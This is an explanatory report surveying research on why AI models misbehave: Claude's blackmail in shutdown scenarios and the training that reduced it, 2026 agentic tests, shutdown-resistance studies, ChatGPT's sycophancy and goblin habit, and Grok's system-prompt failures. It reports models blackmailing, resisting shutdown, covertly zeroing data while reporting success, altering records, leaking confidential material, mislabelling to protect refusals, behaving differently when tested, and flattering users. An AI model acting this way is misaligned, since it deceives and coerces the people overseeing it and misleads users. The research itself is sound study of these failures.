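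Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic think this explanation is largely right. They experimented mostly on Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and their base models. Anthropic had finished pretraining both models before it published the 2025 study, so neither could have learned the blackmail scenario from accounts of the study.

### Changing the name and the stories

One test gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research and varied the AI's name. The model misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, although the rate for Claude was still quite high. This suggests that fine-tuning had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that the model relied more on pretraining when the prompt gave it a different character. The test doesn't show which pretraining text was responsible. It also involved sabotage, so we can't be sure the name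 matters as much for blackmail.

The researchers then tried to change what the base model had learned about AIs. They trained it further on fictional stories, totalling 14 million tokens (fragments of text), in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, the document that sets out Anthropic's principles for Claude. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. They next fine-tuned the model on general chats and compared it with a version that had not been trained on the stories. Training on the stories significantly reduced misbehaviour on "honeypots", test scenarios that give a model an opportunity to do something harmful.

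The comparison didn't include a third version trained on 14 million tokens of stories about something else, so some of the improvement could have come from additional training on fiction of any kind. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what the stories need to contain. They wrote some later stories to portray good "mental health", such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but they say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

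A larger collection combined stories with documents that discussed the constitution and were written to look like ordinary web pages, papers and podcast transcripts. Training on it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the rate kept falling as the collection grew to about 350 million tokens.

The starting rate of 65% is also evidence for the role of pretraining data. At that point the model had gone through only pretraining and a fairly light round of fine-tuning on general chats, so blackmail was already common before the rest of Claude's training could have taught it. This is close to a test of the base model, though the chats came from a production training run and might have passed on some habits of an earlier Claude.

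### Training on reasons

The most obvious way to fill a gap in safety training, adding examples of the missing situation, had only a modest effect when Kutasov and colleagues tried it. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced a honeypot much like the test and did not misbehave. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to 15%.

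They then generated new answers with an added instruction that encouraged openness and respect for rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still behaved well in every transcript, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

A set of ordinary advice chats did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these chats the user faces the ethical dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. The most important step in preparing them was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. When the researchers left that step out, the rate rose to 19%.

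These results are strong evidence that safety training was one cause, because changing it nearly eliminated the behaviour while the pretraining stayed the same. They also show that a lack of relevant scenarios was not the whole problem, since training on 10,000 scenarios close to the test barely helped. Kutasov and colleagues think the training lacked ethical reasoning. That is plausible, but the better transcripts may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully the model considered its options.

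Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots of this kind, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from the honeypots, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. A company that looked only at the blackmail test would have wrongly concluded that it had removed the root cause.

### What reinforcement learning could rule out

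If faulty safety rewards had caused the blackmail, more reinforcement learning with such rewards should have made it more common. Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small Claude model in environments designed to teach harmlessness. Before this, one version had trained only on general example answers, while the other three had also trained on constitutional documents. Alignment improved in all four versions during the harmlessness training, and the three trained on the documents remained better aligned.

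This is good evidence against faulty safety rewards as the cause, provided the environments resembled those that Anthropic had used for Claude 4. It is much weaker evidence against bad generalisation from other training, although Kutasov and colleagues take it as evidence against both. The run contained only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it couldn't show what happens when a model also trains on coding or other skills. They acknowledge that their methods would not stop a model from learning reward hacking, another possible source of harmful behaviour in agents.

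A further experiment supports the idea of a gap. The researchers took simple chats containing harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the task, but performance on the honeypots still improved somewhat faster during training. Making the safety training look more like an agent's work seems to have helped it carry over to the honeypots.

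### The "evil AI" explanation

Some press reports reduced these findings to one cause, fiction, as in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026) gave the same reason but also described the new training.

Anthropic encouraged this reading in a post on X, where it called internet text that portrays AI as evil the "original source" of the behaviour. But in the same post, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, it also said that fine-tuning at the time was making the problem neither worse nor better. The experiments suggest two joint causes: pretraining text that made blackmail a likely continuation, and safety training that did too little to change this in agents. Blaming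 the internet is also more comfortable for a vendor than blaming its own safety training, although *Teaching Claude Why* openly acknowledges the second cause.

The gap in safety training is better supported as a root cause than the pretraining data. Anthropic changed the safety training and the blackmail almost disappeared, but it did not repeat the pretraining without stories about evil AIs. It also did not compare fiction with other sources that describe misbehaving AIs, such as news reports and safety research. The claim that Claude probably learned its expectations from science fiction is therefore a reasonable guess.

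The "evil AI" explanation also suggests that the models had picked up a drive for self-preservation from these stories. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, examined whether stated self-preservation affected the decision. They ran the blackmail scenario on four models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models, and collected 20 reasoning traces per model that ended in blackmail. They then returned to each sentence and had the model write the rest again 100 times. They measured a sentence's importance as

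importance = D_KL[p(A′) ‖ p(A)],

where p(A) is the distribution of final actions with the sentence present and p(A′) the distribution when neither the sentence nor anything similar appears. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical.

Sentences about self-preservation had an effect of only about 0.001 to 0.003, less than sentences in which the model planned the blackmail. Macar and colleagues conclude that statements about survival were mostly rationalisations. But they tested only the written statements, so a tendency towards self-preservation could still have influenced the models without appearing in the text.

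### Whether a working remedy identifies the cause

Training on stories about good AIs reduced blackmail, but this doesn't prove that stories about bad AIs caused it. New training can override a behavior whatever its origin. Advice chats, constitutional documents and irrelevant tool descriptions also reduced blackmail, and they can't each have worked by reversing a separate cause of it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pretraining text more directly. They pretrained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, much smaller than a commercial one, and varied only the text about AI. The base models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios.

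The base model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding artificial documents about misbehaving AIs, which made up about 1% of the text, raised it to 51%, while a similar quantity about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, filtering lowered the rate from 40% to 22%, but adding the documents about misbehaving AIs made no difference.

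This is the best evidence that pretraining text about AI can cause misaligned choices. It also shows that the success of a remedy can overstate the harm done by the existing text. On the first set of questions, adding good examples lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, while removing the existing discussion of AI lowered it by only 14. Using the first figure to estimate the harm would overstate it by a factor of about two and a half. The filter also removed technical and neutral writing about AI, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction.

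The pattern changed after fine-tuning. When both models had received the same fine-tuning, the one pretrained on extra documents about bad AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may more easily target behaviour that is prominent in pretraining. They trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting as an agent, so these results may not carry over to Claude. But they make it hard to argue that more "evil AI" text in pretraining must lead to a worse chatbot.

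A conclusive test for Claude would need four models, covering every combination of with and without the suspect pretraining text, and with and without safety training suited to agents. If blackmail requires both the text and the lack of that training, it should be common only in the model that has the text but not the training. Pretraining a large commercial model twice would be very expensive. A vendor could run a cheaper version by adding good or bad documents near the end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that good documents added only in the final 1% had nearly as much effect after fine-tuning as documents added throughout.

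The case is weaker still for models from vendors other than Anthropic. They may have blackmailed for the same two reasons, since they also learned from the web and had probably received most of their safety training in chats. But nobody has published a comparable inquiry into Gemini, GPT or Grok, and even a correct explanation for Claude may not apply to them.

### New failures in summer 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in newer models from six vendors. The tests were again simulations, run with Petri, a program in which one model plays the people and tools that surround the model under test. The researchers describe four kinds of failure.

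In the sabotage scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment that would remove some of a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the approved data with zeros, reported a successful run, and admitted the change only when a colleague asked directly. In the fraud scenario, the founder of a failed startup wants to hide from investors that he paid himself $35,000, and many models altered company records for him.

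In the disclosure scenario, an AI company publishes a misleading safety claim. Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors. When the system blocked the message, the model gave evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a question for a chat channel shared with researchers at other labs. The counts below cover only runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission.

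In the labelling task, a model labels whether another model followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused, for example, to help with mass surveillance. According to the prompt, answers labelled "non-compliant" will be used to train such refusals away. Each tested model made 90 labelling attempts and had 20 runs in each of the other scenarios.

| Model | Covert sabotage | Altered records | Unauthorised disclosure | Wrong labels |
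|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 74% |

Unlike blackmail in 2025, these failures differ a lot from vendor to vendor. The comparison needs care because Lynch and colleagues developed each scenario by trying it repeatedly on particular models, so a low rate may only mean that nobody had found the version that would make that model fail. The samples are also small. Three disclosures in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 36%.

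The labelling result is the most informative about causes because the researchers changed only one sentence. When the prompt said that "compliant" answers would be trained away instead, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels fell from 74% to 3%, so the stated consequence of the label was causing the errors. A stricter definition of compliance also reduced them, and several Claude models then often declined to give a label, which Anthropic's constitution permits.

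The idea that the model falls back on its pretraining doesn't explain this failure very well. In its reasoning text, Claude often defends the refusals as morally right, and models from other vendors, which presumably learned from similar web text, made far fewer errors. It seems more likely that fine-tuning taught Claude to favour such refusals, which it then protected in a way Anthropic did not want. If so, training that emphasises ethical reasons could reduce blackmail while making this failure more likely. As far as we know, nobody has tested that.

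### The objection that the scenarios are contrived

Many people doubt that such tests reveal much about ordinary use. The 2025 study acknowledges that its scenarios were deliberately designed to leave the model no harmless way to reach its goal. It also raises the concern of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun shown on stage must eventually go off. A prompt that mentions both an affair and a shutdown strongly hints that the model should connect them.

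This is a good reason not to read 96% as a prediction about office software. It is less of a problem for the experiments on causes, which compared the effects of different training in the same scenarios. The objection is also partly consistent with Anthropic's explanation, since a model that finishes the story its prompt has begun is falling back on pretraining. We still don't know how often real work would look enough like a story to trigger this behavior.

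Most of the evidence suggests that models blackmail less when they recognise a test, which counts against the worry that they are just playing along. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it decided the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it decided it was being tested. That is only a correlation, but Lynch and colleagues also cite an experiment that suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Anthropic had trained on honeypots. Its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, so its apparently perfect score was partly due to recognising the test.

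Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested a much wider range of situations in *SurvAIval*. They gave 15 models from six developers 142 scenarios in which a simulated person hands an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or give up access. The agents resisted or stalled in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. Replacing permanent deletion with a restriction reduced the share of runs in which an agent blocked the desired outcome, from 24% to 12%. Telling agents they were in a test reduced resistance only from 68% to 60%, so recognizing the test was probably not the main cause there.

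The rates ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%, while Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. These differences between models from the same company again suggest that fine-tuning matters a great deal, though model size could also matter. In 43% of the cases counted against it, Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the human, which many users would consider reasonable.

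Something similar has happened outside a test. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on the OpenClaw software and submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. We can't tell from one case how common this is, but no researcher had set up the situation to provoke it.

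## Flattery and verbal habits traced to reward signals

The blackmail appeared in tests, but ChatGPT's excessive flattery in April 2025 and its later habit of mentioning goblins appeared in ordinary use. OpenAI investigated both and attributed them largely to reward signals. The flattery arrived with one update and went away when OpenAI withdrew that update, but the goblin habit recurred in several versions, so OpenAI had much more to compare.

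### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

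The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the clicks have a weight of 0.3, the totals are

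honest: 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.95
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87,

so training still favours honesty. Now suppose another change gives flattering answers an extra 0.1. Without the clicks, the honest answer would still win by 0.8 to 0.7. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.97 to 0.95, and reinforcement learning makes flattery more common. Engineers who tested each change separately would have seen no reversal.

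OpenAI had also seen cases where memory, which lets ChatGPT use details from a person's earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research makes memory a more plausible contributor. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) placed a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user before that user's message and measured how often 14 models agreed when they should have objected. The rate rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question, so memory may matter less in ordinary use than in this test.

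### How firmly OpenAI stated the cause

OpenAI's explanation became more specific within days. On 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a longer account on 2 May, it named the thumbs signal but called its explanation an early assessment, saying only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

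The two accounts are hard to reconcile on thumbs feedback. The April statement described it as something OpenAI already used to teach its models, but the May account said the update had introduced a reward signal based on it. Willison took this to be the first time OpenAI had used the feedback in this way, which surprised him because the company had been collecting it for a couple of years. Perhaps earlier models had learned from it by another method. If it had already served as a reward without causing trouble, the weight the update gave it would matter more than the fact that it was used.

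The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, but OpenAI undid all the changes at once and has published no ablation showing which of them was responsible. The thumbs signal is therefore a plausible leading explanation, but it has not been established as the root cause. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not measure sycophancy, and the company released the update despite some testers' misgivings.

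### Goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly saw its models' habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found the increases especially alarming.

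Mentions increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a lead in its usage data. ChatGPT's users could choose a personality, and one of the options, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342.

The ratio between these figures is about 78, so a Nerdy response contained 78 times as many goblins, on average, as any other response.

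This concentration counts against the idea that the model simply picked up an internet trend. As OpenAI points out, a broad trend should have spread the word "goblin" more evenly across ChatGPT's answers. Web text may still explain the model's first uses of the word, but it doesn't explain a 78-fold difference in use between personalities.

OpenAI thinks the Nerdy system prompt also partly explains the quirk, because it included instructions to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Users' interests could have contributed too, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more often about fantasy games.

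OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had no effect on the score, this would have happened in about half of them. Since the tasks were the same, differences in what users ask can't explain the result. OpenAI does not report how many datasets it checked or how large the score differences were, so the strength of the incentive is unclear.

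The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The prompt can't explain the rise in answers that didn't use it, so training seems to have made the model more likely to use such words in general. A control run without the Nerdy reward would have provided stronger evidence that this reward was responsible.

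OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, but it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had, so the Nerdy prompt was not the root cause, or at least not the only one.

### How a model's answers re-enter its training

OpenAI explains the spread of the habit by a feedback loop:

1. Engineers reward playful answers in one setting, here the Nerdy personality.
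2. Some of the high-scoring answers happen to contain a creature word. The score applies to the whole answer, so training reinforces the word along with the playfulness.
3. The word becomes more frequent in the answers that the model writes during further training, including answers in other settings.
4. Engineers collect some of these answers and use them as examples for fine-tuning. The model now learns the word by imitation, even where no reward favours it.
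5. The model uses the word more readily, and its answers can pass the habit on when engineers reuse them.

There is direct evidence for most of these steps. OpenAI searched the example answers for GPT-5.5 and found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that the names of other creatures were overused, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

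It is less certain how much the recycled examples contributed to the goblins' return in GPT-5.5. That model's training had begun before OpenAI found the root cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI later removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Doing both was sensible, but even if the goblins disappeared completely, OpenAI could not tell from that which repair had worked. In the meantime, the company added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex to suppress them.

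Because of this loop, a reward signal may have caused a failure even if the failure returns after the signal is removed. The signal could have started the habit in an earlier version of the model, whose answers then carried it into the new one. A fair test would have to remove both the signal and those answers.

### Sycophancy in other vendors' models

Researchers had documented sycophancy across vendors well before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. They also repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a famous poem, even though they could name the right poet when asked. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user objected.

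All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people would prefer, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model for Claude 2, which supplies a reward based on how much it predicts raters will like an answer. It scored persuasive sycophantic answers above bare corrections 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, while others were already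 present when it began, so the researchers thought earlier training probably contributed.

More recent models have the same problem. Jason Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI flattery?"), describes a study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and others published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers gave real requests for personal advice to 11 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and other developers. People who answered the same requests endorsed the user's conduct 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 49 percentage points higher on average. In about 2,000 stories where most Reddit commenters had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

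The *Science* study also ran experiments with 2,405 people. Participants who talked to a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise, but they also trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again. Any vendor that trains on users' approval could therefore end up with a flattering model without copying a rival.

Even so, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested varied widely. When given no user profile, they agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases, and some of Anthropic's models were close to zero. If vendors do share a pressure towards flattery, some have resisted it much better than others.

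### How strongly people reward flattery

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used three public collections of human judgments to check whether raters prefer agreement. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other answer in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

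The collections differed most when users were wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. It therefore matters a lot who rates the answers and in what role. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are probably more like Chatbot Arena's votes, because both come from users judging answers to their own questions.

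A small preference in the ratings can produce a larger one in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning that raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. The ideal result is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, β is the strength of optimisation, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Sycophancy on a prompt increases exactly when sycophantic answers have a higher average value of exp(βr) than the others.

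Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns one more point of reward than every correction. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e (about 2.7), which raises the rate to 40%. With β = 2, the rate rises to 65%. If the model had never agreed with the belief to begin with, the rate would stay at zero. This kind of reward amplifies behaviour the model already shows, so both the reward and the earlier training can be necessary to produce the failure. The same presumably applies to the habit of mentioning goblins.

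The reward can also come from a language model, which many vendors now use to score answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring instructions for 20 desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. Its instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each value and on its opposite. In all 20 pairs, training on the value produced more inappropriate agreement than training on its opposite, with averages of 39.9% and 36.9%. The researchers had picked these values as likely to favour agreement, and 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects. The experiment shows that well-meant scoring instructions can cause sycophancy, but not how often vendors' instructions do so.

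### Which stage of training adds it

If preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, it should appear mostly after a developer trains a model on them. Researchers can check this on open models whose developers release the weights after each training stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on three such models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They measured how often a model gave up a correct answer after rebuttals, agreed with a user's stated opinion, and showed "social" sycophancy, such as validating users or avoiding direct advice. In the table, preference training means learning from pairs of answers with one marked as better.

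| Test | Model | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Gives up correct answer | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Gives up correct answer | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Agrees with opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
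| Agrees with opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social sycophancy | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social sycophancy | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data are more to blame than human preferences.

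That conclusion is reasonable for these three models, but little can be inferred from it about GPT-4o. OLMo 3's preference pairs, for instance, came mostly from comparisons between AI models and included no thumbs-up clicks from users. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that frontier models wrote many of the example answers. Those models had already been through preference training, so human preferences may have influenced the open models one stage earlier than the table indicates.

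Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of models from five families and separated the influence of a user's claim from the model's initial confidence:

push = log(p₀(own) / p₀(claimed)) − log(p₁(own) / p₁(claimed)),

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the model's own answer and the claimed one before and after it reads the claim. If the probabilities go from 90% and 5% to 60% and 30%, the push is 2.2. The model's initial lead was 2.9, so it keeps its answer. A model can thus seem resistant to flattery merely because it started out more confident.

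Every base model shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user replied to a correct answer with only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept it. Every fine-tuned version dropped the correct answer more often than its base model did, at every level of confidence. The shift towards claims in the prompt therefore seems to come from pretraining, while fine-tuning seems to make models more likely to drop correct answers when a user objects.

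This conflicts with Yang and colleagues' finding that base models gave up correct answers at high rates. Their rebuttals escalated to detailed justifications and citations, which may explain the difference. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, also found that models yielded before fine-tuning in most of 30 lineages. They wrote the model's first answer so that every version had to defend the same verdict.

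In OLMo 3, the extra tendency to change a verdict when the user disagreed rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, just as its developers began mixing instructions into the later pretraining text. A base model may therefore learn some assistant behaviour during pretraining. But Apertus, whose pretraining text also included instruction-style sources, showed little of this tendency until it was trained on example answers.

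### Flattery in harmless-looking data

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when a reader would notice no sycophancy in the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer under pressure 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. For nearly half of the preference pairs, OLMo 3's developers simply marked an answer from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as better than one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one.

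When Blank and colleagues trained only on these pairs, the rate reached 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts, answers and training method were the same in both runs, so this is unusually strong evidence about a cause.

Only 11 examples in the preference dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model wrongly backing down. Across 15 further training runs with various pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the student model's rate. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. A vendor can't find this signal by searching for flattering sentences, the way OpenAI could find mentions of goblins by searching for a word.

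Preference training has different effects with different data. All three teams that examined Tülu 3 found that its own preference training slightly reduced its tendency to back down. When Blank and colleagues replaced its preference pairs with answers from the two Qwen models, the rate at which it backed down more than doubled. A vendor that trains a model on a rival's answers can therefore acquire the rival's sycophancy without either company intending it. We don't know how often this happens in commercial models.

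### Shared preferences, methods and text

Pretraining text probably explains why so many models defer to users' claims, but not the sudden change in GPT-4o, since OpenAI's updates repeat only the later stages of training. The reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have added to a tendency the model already had.

Users' liking for agreement is a plausible shared cause of sycophancy wherever vendors train on users' ratings. It is less convincing as the whole explanation, because some groups of raters hardly favour agreement and the open models became sycophantic without a signal from users' clicks. Shared methods, such as using AI models to write examples and judge answers, could also cause sycophancy and could spread the effects of one company's ratings to other companies' models. The evidence fits a combination of these causes better than any single one, and the combination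 probably differs between vendors.

Models with similar rates of sycophancy can also have different weaknesses. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions the released Tülu 3 would yield on under pressure. Using the version of Tülu 3 from after preference training removed 85% of the prediction error that remained after accounting for the released model's answers without pressure. Using a model that other developers had fine-tuned from the same base removed only 19%. Two vendors' models could therefore flatter users equally often but yield on largely different questions, so a test set built from one model's failures may miss many of the other's.

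## Failures caused by system prompts, product code and serving faults

OpenAI traced its models' flattery and talk of goblins mainly to training, which changes a model's weights. A chatbot can also fail without any change to the weights, because of the instructions, software or machines around the model. These faults are usually easier to trace than faults in training because they often begin within hours of a change and end when an engineer reverses it.

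Several of the best-known cases come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot, Grok, replies publicly to users who mention it on Musk's social network X, so many people can see a failure at once.

### Grok's failures from February to July 2025

In February 2025 users noticed that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone and the company removed it once people pointed it out. The evidence that the instruction caused the behaviour is strong, because users could read it and it described the behaviour exactly. Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that the system was working, but it worked only because outsiders were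 reading the prompt, and they found the line after it was in use.

Briefly in May, Grok inserted false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code review to modify the chatbot, but the company did not disclose the modification. Grok also generated replies stating that its prompt required it to accept the story as real. Those replies are weak evidence, because a model can make up an instruction as easily as a citation. Grok's apparent return to normal the next day is stronger evidence.

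A changed prompt and a changed model can produce much the same obsession, so the symptom alone would not have pointed to a prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* compares the episode with Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic amplified the parts of a model that represent the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude brought the bridge into everything. xAI's account is plausible, but outsiders had no way to check it. When Grok later questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews, xAI blamed the same modification.

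xAI then promised extra checks in its code review, constant monitoring, and controls to stop employees from changing the prompt without permission. It also said it would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The worst failure came less than two months later, on 8 July, when Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Many people suspected the published prompt, which xAI had just changed. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that one new instruction was to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Another was not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the second instruction on the day of the posts, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

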